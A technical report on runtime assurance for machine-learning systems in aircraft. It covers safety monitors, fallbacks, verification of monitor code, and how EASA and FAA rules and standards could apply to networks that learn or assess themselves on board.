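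A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. A second program, the contingency manager, then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It bases the command on both the aircraft's position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise.

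A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its main purpose is to let the aircraft resume taxiing after a temporary slowdown or stop. Unlike the confidence estimates in the earlier simulation studies, it is not the main protection against leaving the runway.

To provoke errors, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at 16:00, while another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) likewise concludes that the architecture can maintain safety when the network is defective.

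Cofer presents the results as individual runs, without rates for missed errors or unnecessary stops, so they do not support a figure like one miss in 10,000. They do show that the components worked together and that the monitors could contain the effects of at least one realistic type of defect, a network used at the wrong time of day.

The choice of monitors helps keep their errors separate from the network's, since GPS does not depend on sunlight. But the selector could still choose a monitor whose estimate was wrong and whose stated confidence was too high. The monitors also exchange data, so if the vision monitor identified another painted line as the centreline, the error could reach the satellite monitor through a correction and the inertial monitor through its starting position. Proof that the selector follows its specification would not prevent this.

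### Avoiding another aircraft

The project team next worked on collision avoidance, where the aircraft cannot stop. They aimed to keep it at the required distance from other aircraft, under stated assumptions about how those aircraft would behave. The work progressed from analysis to a flight test.

Cofer (2023) outlines a design in which an alert about an approaching aircraft starts two planners, a neural network and a conventional backup. The runtime assurance software predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan, then checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart. A selector passes one plan to the program that flies the aircraft. This is safer than waiting for a bad manoeuvre to begin, because the software can reject a bad plan while there is still time to use the other one.

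Cofer lists test scenarios that include different encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. The software could also replan to look further ahead. As in the taxiing demonstration, a defective network makes the test more informative because a good one might never activate the backup.

The protection depends on the predicted path of the other aircraft. Suppose the intruder flies at 60 metres per second and the monitor predicts a straight path. If the intruder instead turns at 3 degrees per second, it will be about 1.3 kilometres from the predicted position after 30 seconds. Both plans could then be unsafe, even though the software checked each correctly. Frequent replanning reduces the error but leaves less time for an effective manoeuvre.

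NASA has also tested runtime assurance on small unmanned aircraft intended for cities. The system that Ancel (2024) describes assesses risk during flight and works independently of the autopilot, which has not been assured. Either the system or the pilot can start the response to a dangerous situation. Having a pilot adds protection during a flight test but makes it harder to tell how safe the automatic part would be alone.

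### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), uses no machine learning. It prevents a controllable aircraft from flying into the ground, for example when the pilot has lost consciousness. Brat and Pai write that the system warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The pilot has the role of the complex function.

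The monitor predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map. If waiting any longer would make the recovery too late, the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and the pilot then regains control. The designers put doing no harm first and not interfering with the pilot's task second, both ahead of preventing collisions. A system that pulled up unnecessarily during low-level flight would be dangerous, and pilots might switch it off.

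The US Air Force has equipped F-16s with Auto GCAS since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic monitor and fallback can prevent fatal accidents outside a test programme, but it does not establish the miss rate. Even if a system worked in ten emergencies out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A full assessment would also have to count the accidents Auto GCAS failed to prevent and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

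Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for a camera-based network. Terrain hardly changes, so engineers can map it in advance, and they know how an F-16 responds to a pull-up. The fallback lasts only seconds and leaves the aircraft in a state the pilot can handle. A monitor that has to recognise a vehicle on a taxiway has no advance map of the hazard. The success of Auto GCAS therefore supports using runtime assurance where the hazard can be detected with conventional sensors and stored data, whatever technology controls the aircraft.

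### A network that learned in flight

The F-15 that Schweiger and colleagues cite as an example of online learning belonged to NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which was meant to help a damaged aircraft stay controllable. In the later version, a conventional controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and a neural network added corrections when the actual response differed. The network adjusted these corrections during the flight.

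NASA tested it by simulating damage in flight. In one series of flights, the software froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, which disturbs pitch and also makes the aircraft roll. With the network learning, the response in pitch generally improved, but the aircraft became harder to fly in roll, where pilots encountered a tendency towards oscillation. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses reinforce each other.

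The pilot could switch off the experimental controller and return to conventional control, so the tests did not depend on the network always learning correctly. They show that a network can adapt usefully in a real aircraft under supervision and in planned conditions, but not how it would behave after months of unsupervised learning.

NASA researchers also developed an onboard tool to estimate how much confidence to place in the network's output. It treated the network's learned weights as uncertain and calculated an error bar around the output. In the simplest case, the output is a single weight w multiplied by an input x. If the standard deviation of w is 0.1, that of the output is 0.1 when x is 1 and 0.5 when x is 5. The same uncertainty in the weights therefore produces a wider error bar in some flight conditions than in others.

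A widening error bar can indicate that the network has not settled, which is more useful for an online learner than a pre-flight test result. But the error bar describes uncertainty about the network's output and does not establish that the whole aircraft is stable. An oscillation may also depend on control delays and the pilot, which the calculation does not cover, so a monitor would still have to observe the aircraft's motion.

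Researchers have more recently tried to fit such controllers into a certification argument. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) consider neural network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military airworthiness criteria, partly because the controllers may continue to learn. The paper examines a form of runtime assurance that filters the controller's commands. Such a filter changes an unsafe command as little as necessary instead of switching to a different controller.

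For a taxiing aircraft, a filter might limit the speed at which it approaches the edge of the permitted area:

sideways speed ≤ 0.5 × remaining distance

The aircraft could drift outwards at up to 0.5 metres per second when it was 1 metre from the limit, but only at up to 0.1 metres per second when it was 20 centimetres away. The network could keep learning because the rule applies to whatever it commands. This approach avoids an abrupt handover, but engineers need an accurate model of how the aircraft responds. On a wet taxiway, a command that should have kept the drift within the allowed speed might not do so. If damage changes the aircraft, the filter's model may become wrong in the situation for which the designers wanted a learning controller.

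F3269 includes an appendix on a neural network for the adaptive flight control of an unmanned aircraft, so its drafters evidently considered this use. An industry study, *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), was more cautious. It presents the conclusions of an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The members saw a role for runtime assurance but advised against adaptive learning, and they expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be limited to systems trained during development.

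### Functions without a safe fallback

AFE 87 identifies a basic limit of the architecture. An independent monitor works well if conventional avionics could also perform the function and machine learning only makes it more efficient or accurate. But manufacturers also want machine learning for functions that conventional technology cannot provide. For those functions, there may be no conventional way to check the result and no fallback.

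The project's example is an image classifier. It might be required to identify 93 per cent of images correctly, but a monitor cannot tell from one image and one answer whether it meets that requirement. Voting among several networks does not solve the problem, because their errors may not be independent. Redman and colleagues suggest checking a different property. If the classifier is meant to help the aircraft avoid obstacles, the monitor only has to confirm that the aircraft stays far enough away from them.

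This works if another sensor can detect the obstacle. Position broadcasts may be enough to detect other aircraft, but a bird or a person on the runway does not broadcast a position. AFE 87 also considers monitors that examine values inside the network. These monitors do not need a conventional version of the function, but engineers have to know which internal values indicate danger, and the earlier simulation results for such monitors were weak.

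Even a monitor that detects every error is of little use without a suitable response. AFE 87 calls this the steering problem and notes that the solution differs by application. A satellite can often point its antenna in a fixed direction, restart and wait for instructions. An aircraft on final approach may be able to climb away and try again, but this may be unsafe if it is short of fuel or another aircraft is crossing above. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor could activate it, which is much more demanding than testing it under normal conditions.

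Monitors can also give conflicting commands, as when one commands a climb to avoid terrain while another commands a descent to avoid traffic. Redman and colleagues note that a single event often sets off many cockpit alarms, and they expect the same of monitors. Engineers would have to set priorities before the flight and show that no combination of responses is harmful. This work is a small part of the safety assessment that runtime assurance leaves to engineers on the ground, and it grows with each monitor they add.

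Sometimes the system can drop part of a function instead of replacing it. Torens and colleagues apply this to a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. It uses positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio (ADS-B), which can be wrong or forged, so a monitor compares them with measurements from a second sensor. If the data is not good enough for full guidance, the system can suppress certain warnings or allow only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres.

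This design needs no separate recovery function because the pilot can still look out of the window in good weather. Torens and colleagues believe it could suit any function that can safely fail by switching off. On an aircraft without a pilot, switching off traffic avoidance would remove the protection when the data was doubtful, so the aircraft would need another way to avoid other traffic.

### Verifying the monitor

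Runtime assurance moves much of the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor. Torens and colleagues state that the monitor must meet the highest DAL that the function requires. Engineers must validate that the monitor checks the right property and verify that the finished program checks it correctly.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) covers the verification of monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses to monitor experimental vehicles such as drones. An engineer describes the property to be monitored as a calculation on streams of data, for example that the average of the last five temperature readings must stay below a limit. Copilot then generates a program in C, a common language for embedded software. The program uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops or recursion.

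A mistake in Copilot could still produce a program that differs from the description. Proving that Copilot translates every possible monitor correctly would be a very large project, so the team built a tool, CopilotVerifier, that checks each translation separately. It proves two things:

1. The original monitor and the C program start in matching states.
2. If their states match before a step and both receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their states still match afterwards.

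Together, these establish that the two behave identically for any number of steps, which no finite series of tests could do. The tool also checks for operations with no defined result in C. For example, a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so adding 42 to a number near that limit can make the program behave unpredictably. CopilotVerifier either proves that such a failure cannot happen or shows that the original monitor would fail for the same inputs.

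The tool found mistakes in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. A function that should return the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, although the language defines the result as 0. A monitor that used this function to detect a stationary aircraft could have classified it as moving. The developers have corrected all the reported mistakes. Scott and colleagues completed the verifier in just under a year by building on existing tools, so an ordinary industrial project could produce this kind of proof.

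The proof covers the C program after translation into an intermediate form, so it does not rule out later errors in producing the machine code. It also relies on the correctness of the proof tools, and it does not show that the sensors deliver good data or that the engineer described the right property.

An example published by Torens and colleagues for their monitoring language, RTLola, shows how easily both kinds of mistake arise. One requirement limits the error in the measured direction of another aircraft to 0.8 degrees at distances over 14 nautical miles. The printed description treats the requirement as met when the error is greater than 0.8 degrees and raises an alarm otherwise. Taken literally, it would raise an alarm for an error of 0.5 degrees and accept one of 3 degrees.

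The generated code printed beside it has a different mistake, two missing pairs of brackets that change the formula for the direction error. At a distance of 5 kilometres, the result is about −1.49 instead of 0.08. These are short illustrations, not flight software, and a test would probably reveal both mistakes. A proof like CopilotVerifier's would detect the missing brackets, because the code no longer matches the description, but it would miss the reversed comparison, because that mistake is in the description itself. Correctly translated code would then raise the alarm at the wrong times.

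## What regulators and standards bodies accept today

A proof that a monitor's code matches its description helps a manufacturer only if an aviation authority accepts the proof as evidence. Authorities use settled methods for conventional software but are still working out what evidence to accept for machine learning.

EASA has an AI roadmap, a concept paper that it expands with each issue, and a formal proposal for rules. The FAA also has an AI roadmap. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard.

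| Text | Date | Status in early October 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Action plan | AI throughout aviation |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Preliminary guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight |
| FAA AI safety roadmap | 2024 | Action plan | Safety of AI in aviation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 | The same two kinds of use as Issue 02 |
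| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds further AI techniques and advanced automation |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (SAE and EUROCAE) | Planned for 31 December 2026 | Unpublished draft | Aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning |

Most of the European dates come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites EUROCAE's own page, which still listed the joint standard as a draft on 2 October.

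### What a manufacturer can use now

Issue 02 of the concept paper is the most practical of these texts for a European manufacturer. In it, EASA lists a first set of objectives but warns that they are not definitive guidance and do not guarantee approval. EASA can apply them to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and the applicant will handle an unusual technical question.

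EASA also limits how critical the first applications may be. It will initially accept networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) only up to DAL C, and those that find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning) only up to DAL D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that methods for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

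This would allow the taxiing camera to use a network that reads signs aloud to the pilot, or one that brakes the aircraft while the pilot can override it, but not one that guides an aircraft without a pilot. Even at DAL C, the applicant would have to close the gaps that Dmitriev and colleagues found.

A monitor might not help the applicant avoid the limit. Engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower DAL if the rest of the system protects against its errors. EASA advises against this inside an "AI/ML constituent", the group of hardware and software items that contains the network. An applicant who wanted to rely on a monitor would have to agree with EASA on which items belong to that group.

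The rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, does not yet change how aircraft are approved. According to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency will first write a general framework based on Issue 02, then adapt the regulations for each field, including the one for new aircraft designs. The 2025 proposal is part of the general framework. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal for individual fields.

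The EU's AI Act is the reason for the proposal. Its duties for AI in the safety components of products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For civil aviation, however, the Act mostly leaves such requirements to aviation law, so EASA's rules will determine what an aircraft may do.

The FAA's plans are less specific than EASA's. The FAA gives no dates for any milestone, whereas EASA anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 in which it would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. Applicants would then know when to approach the FAA, but not what evidence would be enough.

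The FAA states on *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine learning work, that assurance of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

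The joint standard could fill part of this gap. Its committee, formed in 2019, first examined why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. SAE International published that analysis as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Reviewers could comment on a draft of the standard in August and September 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The current target is six months later. After publication, an authority would still have to recognise the standard before applicants could use it as a means of compliance.

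### Learning after approval

None of these texts gives manufacturers an accepted way to certify a network that keeps learning in flight. The FAA's roadmap calls for separate methods for such systems but does not supply them.

In Issue 02, EASA describes learning as part of development. It extends development assurance to "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The aim is a network that meets its requirements and performs adequately on unseen data. Engineers would do this work before approval. If the sign reader learned while the aircraft was taxiing, the learning process would start again with no one to check it.

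The scope of the rulemaking proposal also leaves open whether learning stops before the flight. The proposal builds on Issue 02, which covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but these terms describe only the data a network learns from.

EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in the draft of Issue 03. In this technique, a program learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good outcomes. The training can take place entirely in a simulator, after which engineers freeze the result, so EASA's addition of the technique does not imply that an aircraft may keep learning by trial and error in flight. The first edition of the joint standard will probably not cover reinforcement learning fully, since EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps for June 2027.

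Issue 02 covers only machine learning, and the Stuttgart platform does not learn, so PAFA would have to meet the ordinary requirements for aircraft systems and software. This could change with the draft Issue 03, which also covers symbolic AI, where programs reason with explicit facts and rules. PAFA's planner searches for arrangements that satisfy a set of rules, so EASA may have to decide whether Issue 03 applies to it.

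### Monitoring in service

EASA expects manufacturers to monitor how a learned component performs after approval. Under Issue 02, the system should record data for continuous safety monitoring and for investigating incidents and accidents. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, data drift (a gradual change in the data the system receives), cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

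Suppose airports replace their signs with brighter ones, and the sign reader begins to miss some of them. The aircraft would record the images and the network's outputs. Engineers would notice the trend, train and test a new version, and apply to change the design. The recorded data would prompt a new assessment, but people would carry it out.

EASA may already have certified an AI-based traffic detection system supported by a continuous safety assessment in service. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify the system early in 2026. The brief account does not describe the assessment, but such an assessment would fit the monitoring EASA asks for elsewhere, in which engineers examine data from the fleet.

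This cycle takes days or weeks, which is acceptable for a frozen network because the version engineers examine is still in service when they finish. If the network changed every day, their conclusions would often apply to a version that no aircraft still used.

### Whether an onboard result can count as evidence

An onboard result counts as added protection if it makes the aircraft brake or return to an earlier network, and as monitoring data if engineers examine it after the flight. Issue 02 covers the first use under "AI safety risk mitigation", which deals with the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain how a network works.

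Self-assurance requires more, because the system's own assessment would have to establish that a new configuration complies with the rules. An authority cannot review this assessment when it approves the aircraft, since the configuration does not exist yet. The manufacturer could instead submit evidence that the assessment software will give the correct result for every configuration it might have to assess, but it would have to persuade the authority to accept that evidence in place of a separate assessment of each configuration.

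In-service results could also help indirectly, because EASA intends to revisit its limits once it has more experience with machine learning. Years of records showing that an onboard assessment agreed with engineers on the ground would give the agency a reason to let the software decide more. The records would be most informative if they included many configurations that the engineers rejected, since even an assessment that approved everything would agree with the engineers on every configuration they approved.

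### Why an approval covers a design and names a company

A type certificate approves an aircraft model's design, as defined by drawings and specifications, and each aircraft built must conform to them. The certificate holder, usually the manufacturer, must keep the design data, report dangerous defects and develop corrections. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare the aircraft with its approved design, and the authority knows which company has to act.

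European and American rules class later changes as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major and need a more demanding approval. A new version of a sign reader that can brake the aircraft would probably be a major change, because it affects how the aircraft operates.

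Nobody could approve each change to a self-configuring aircraft in this way. At the rate the Stuttgart group expected, about six new arrangements an hour, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would produce:

100 × 3,000 × 6 = 1.8 million changes a year

The approved design could include the permitted arrangements of programs and the rules for choosing among them. Moving a program would then count as operating the aircraft, like extending its flaps, rather than changing its design. This works for programs that stay the same. For online learning, the approved design would have to include every network that the training could produce, and the applicant would need evidence that all of them were safe.

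Aviation regulators already delegate many decisions about compliance. In Europe, approved design organisations can approve minor changes themselves, and the FAA authorises company staff to make some findings on its behalf. A virtual qualification authority would extend this practice from people to software. However, regulators can ask an engineer to justify a borderline decision, and they can withdraw a company's approval if the company's judgement is poor. They could order airlines to switch off an onboard assessor, but they cannot hold software accountable for its mistakes.

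In a roadmap passage quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics, the FAA states that, for AI in general, responsibility for meeting the requirements "rests with the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself". The manufacturer would therefore be responsible for every assessment its software made, including those of situations none of its engineers had considered. This would give the manufacturer a strong reason to restrict the software to situations its engineers understood well.

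EASA's concept paper also considers who is responsible for what an AI system does during a flight. It distinguishes three levels: AI that assists people, AI that acts under their full oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. EASA considers the existing division of responsibility unaffected at the first two levels, but says the transfer of authority to the system will need specific attention for advanced automation. It is reasonable to hold a pilot responsible for failing to override a braking command, but hardly for a fault tree that software calculated and approved within a second.

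Storing the records would be easier than reproducing a verdict from them. The taxiing network that Asaadi and colleagues studied has more than two million parameters. At four bytes each, one version takes up about 8 megabytes, so 1,000 aircraft that each saved a new version every day would produce about 8 gigabytes a day. To reproduce a verdict, an investigator would also need the platform model, the known faults and the exact version of the assessment software at the time of the verdict. To understand why the network had changed, the investigator would also need the images it had learned from.

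### Qualifying the software that gives the verdict

Engineers already rely on programs that write or check aircraft software. DO-178C requires engineers to qualify such a tool if it replaces or automates some of their work and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 sets the objectives for five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the harm an error in the tool could do and on the aircraft software's DAL.

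| Use of the tool | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and engineers use the result to omit other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checking tool needs less evidence because it can miss an error but cannot introduce one, and other reviews and tests may still find what it misses. CopilotVerifier would be such a tool if engineers used it on the ground to check a monitor's code.

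No later review could catch a mistake by assessment software on board, because an arrangement would take effect as soon as the software approved it. The software would also be part of the aircraft, so qualifying it as a tool would probably not be enough. Engineers would have to develop it under DO-178C to the DAL of the most critical function it could affect. Moving a fault-tree program that supports DAL A functions from the ground to the aircraft could therefore change the requirement from TQL-5 to DAL A, even if its calculations stayed the same.

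EASA recommends a similar principle for AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If a company relies on the output without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

This principle suggests an intermediate step for self-assurance. After an airline installed new equipment, the aircraft could work out a new arrangement and assess it while parked. An engineer would review the generated fault tree and release the arrangement before the next flight. The software would save much of the work, but the engineer would still be responsible for the decision. For this to count as independent verification, the engineer would have to check the tree against the aircraft's actual wiring and equipment. Reading the tree for plausibility would not reveal a shared cable missing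 from the platform model.

### The Overarching Properties

An applicant whose system does not fit the standards could try to demonstrate directly what the standards are for. The FAA supported the development of three Overarching Properties for this purpose:

- **Intent:** the written definition of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what people need it to do.
- **Correctness:** the finished system does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
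- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

DO-178C lists many objectives for the development process. With the Overarching Properties, the applicant would instead choose the evidence and explain why it establishes all three properties, in effect writing an assurance case.

Innocuity is particularly relevant to neural networks. DO-178C guards against unwanted behaviour by requiring engineers to trace all code to a requirement, but they cannot trace a network's parameters this way. Under innocuity, the applicant could instead argue that a conventional guard will stop the aircraft before the edge of the taxiway, whatever else the sign reader has learned. This argument would cover only the harm that the guard can prevent.

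The properties also help show what an onboard assessment could and could not do. When PAFA moves a program, its intended function stays the same, so the engineers' earlier work on intent remains valid. The onboard software would have to establish correctness again for the new arrangement, for instance by checking deadlines and failure probabilities. For innocuity, it would also have to confirm that the program does not take memory or processor time from other functions. Software can perform these calculations, provided the platform model is accurate.

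Online learning is harder to accommodate because the onboard software can compare the new network only with examples of airport signs, not with a complete definition. If learning also changed the system's objective, even the work on intent would become invalid.

This freedom makes approval less predictable. The applicant and the authority know in advance which documents an established standard requires, but when an argument is written for one system, the authority's specialists have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and two specialists may disagree. The properties also do not lower the required level of safety. An applicant who cannot show under DO-178C and the safety assessment that a network's dangerous errors are rare enough would have the same difficulty arguing for correctness.

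### How much room existing rules leave

Aviation already has several procedures in which people approve a range of options and someone later selects from it. For example, airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft may take off with certain items not working. Engineers and the aviation authority set the conditions for each item beforehand, so the crew and mechanics do not have to repeat the safety assessment.

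Electronic engine controls come closer to self-assurance. They usually have two channels, and an aircraft is allowed to keep flying for a limited time after a fault reduces this redundancy. Engineers calculate the time limits before approval, and the control's own fault detection helps determine which limit applies. The onboard system thus identifies its own condition, but people have already done the analysis that determines how long the aircraft may fly in that condition. Choosing among prepared arrangements, as in the 2024 drone test, would apply the same idea to more situations.

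DO-178C also allows user-modifiable software, which an airline can change without a new review by the authority. An airline might use this to adapt the messages its crews exchange with the company. The manufacturer must set the limits of such changes during the original approval and protect the rest of the software from them. A learned function could qualify if no version of it could affect safety. The sign reader for a pilotless aircraft would not qualify, because the assessment would be meant to permit changes that do affect safety.

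Applicants can also propose methods that no standard describes. EASA can agree to them through a certification review item, and the FAA can write special conditions for a novel feature. A manufacturer could therefore ask for approval of an onboard assessment without waiting for new legislation. The strongest candidate would be a system like PAFA with fixed blocks, a limited set of arrangements and a conventional fallback.

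One reason for caution is scale, because an authority that approved an assessor would approve all its future verdicts at once. If the software wrongly released one arrangement in a million, the fleet of 100 aircraft in the earlier example would fly with nearly two unacceptable arrangements a year. Not all would cause an accident, but nobody would have reviewed them, and every aircraft would carry the same software defect.

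The benefits are also uncertain wherever arrangements prepared in advance would be enough. An authority has little reason to accept a new kind of risk in flight controls while engineers can gain experience in passenger cabins, where the Stuttgart group now intends to start.

Existing rules offer a plausible route for rearranging approved software within limits and for monitors that add protection, but no comparable route for a safety-critical network that learns in service. None of the systems described so far is an approved precedent for such a network. Even Auto GCAS, which is in service, only applies limits that engineers fixed in advance.

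### What an authority would still ask for

The table compares the seven requirements for an onboard assessment with the strongest evidence available for each. The last column is inferred from the approval process and is not an official list.

| Requirement | Best published evidence | What an authority would still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct model of the intended function | The Open Avionics Architecture Model, which engineers already use to plan conventional avionics | Finished descriptions of security needs and degraded modes, and a comparison of the model with the real aircraft |
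| Accurate information about the current state | The forerunner of PAFA recovered from every single fault its developers introduced | Results for combined faults and false reports, and a reliable way to establish where each device is |
| Assessment software developed to the level of the functions it releases | CopilotVerifier's proofs for the code of small monitors | Complete DO-178C evidence for a much larger program, including the software that reads the platform model |
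| Independence from what it assesses | PAFA's design, with a separate partition and an untrusted planner | An operational version, and an analysis of the data, power and hardware that both sides share |
| Verdict within a bounded time | Brunner's method for calculating failure probabilities, published without run times | The longest possible run time on an aircraft computer, and a safe response when time runs out |
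| Evidence that people can inspect | Brunner's conversion of the calculation into a readable fault tree | Records that allow an investigator to repeat each verdict with the same software, model and known faults |
| Safe default after a negative verdict | Auto GCAS in service, and the simulated taxiing aircraft that could slow down or stop | Proof that the fallback is safe from every state in which it may be needed, and approved limits for degraded operation |
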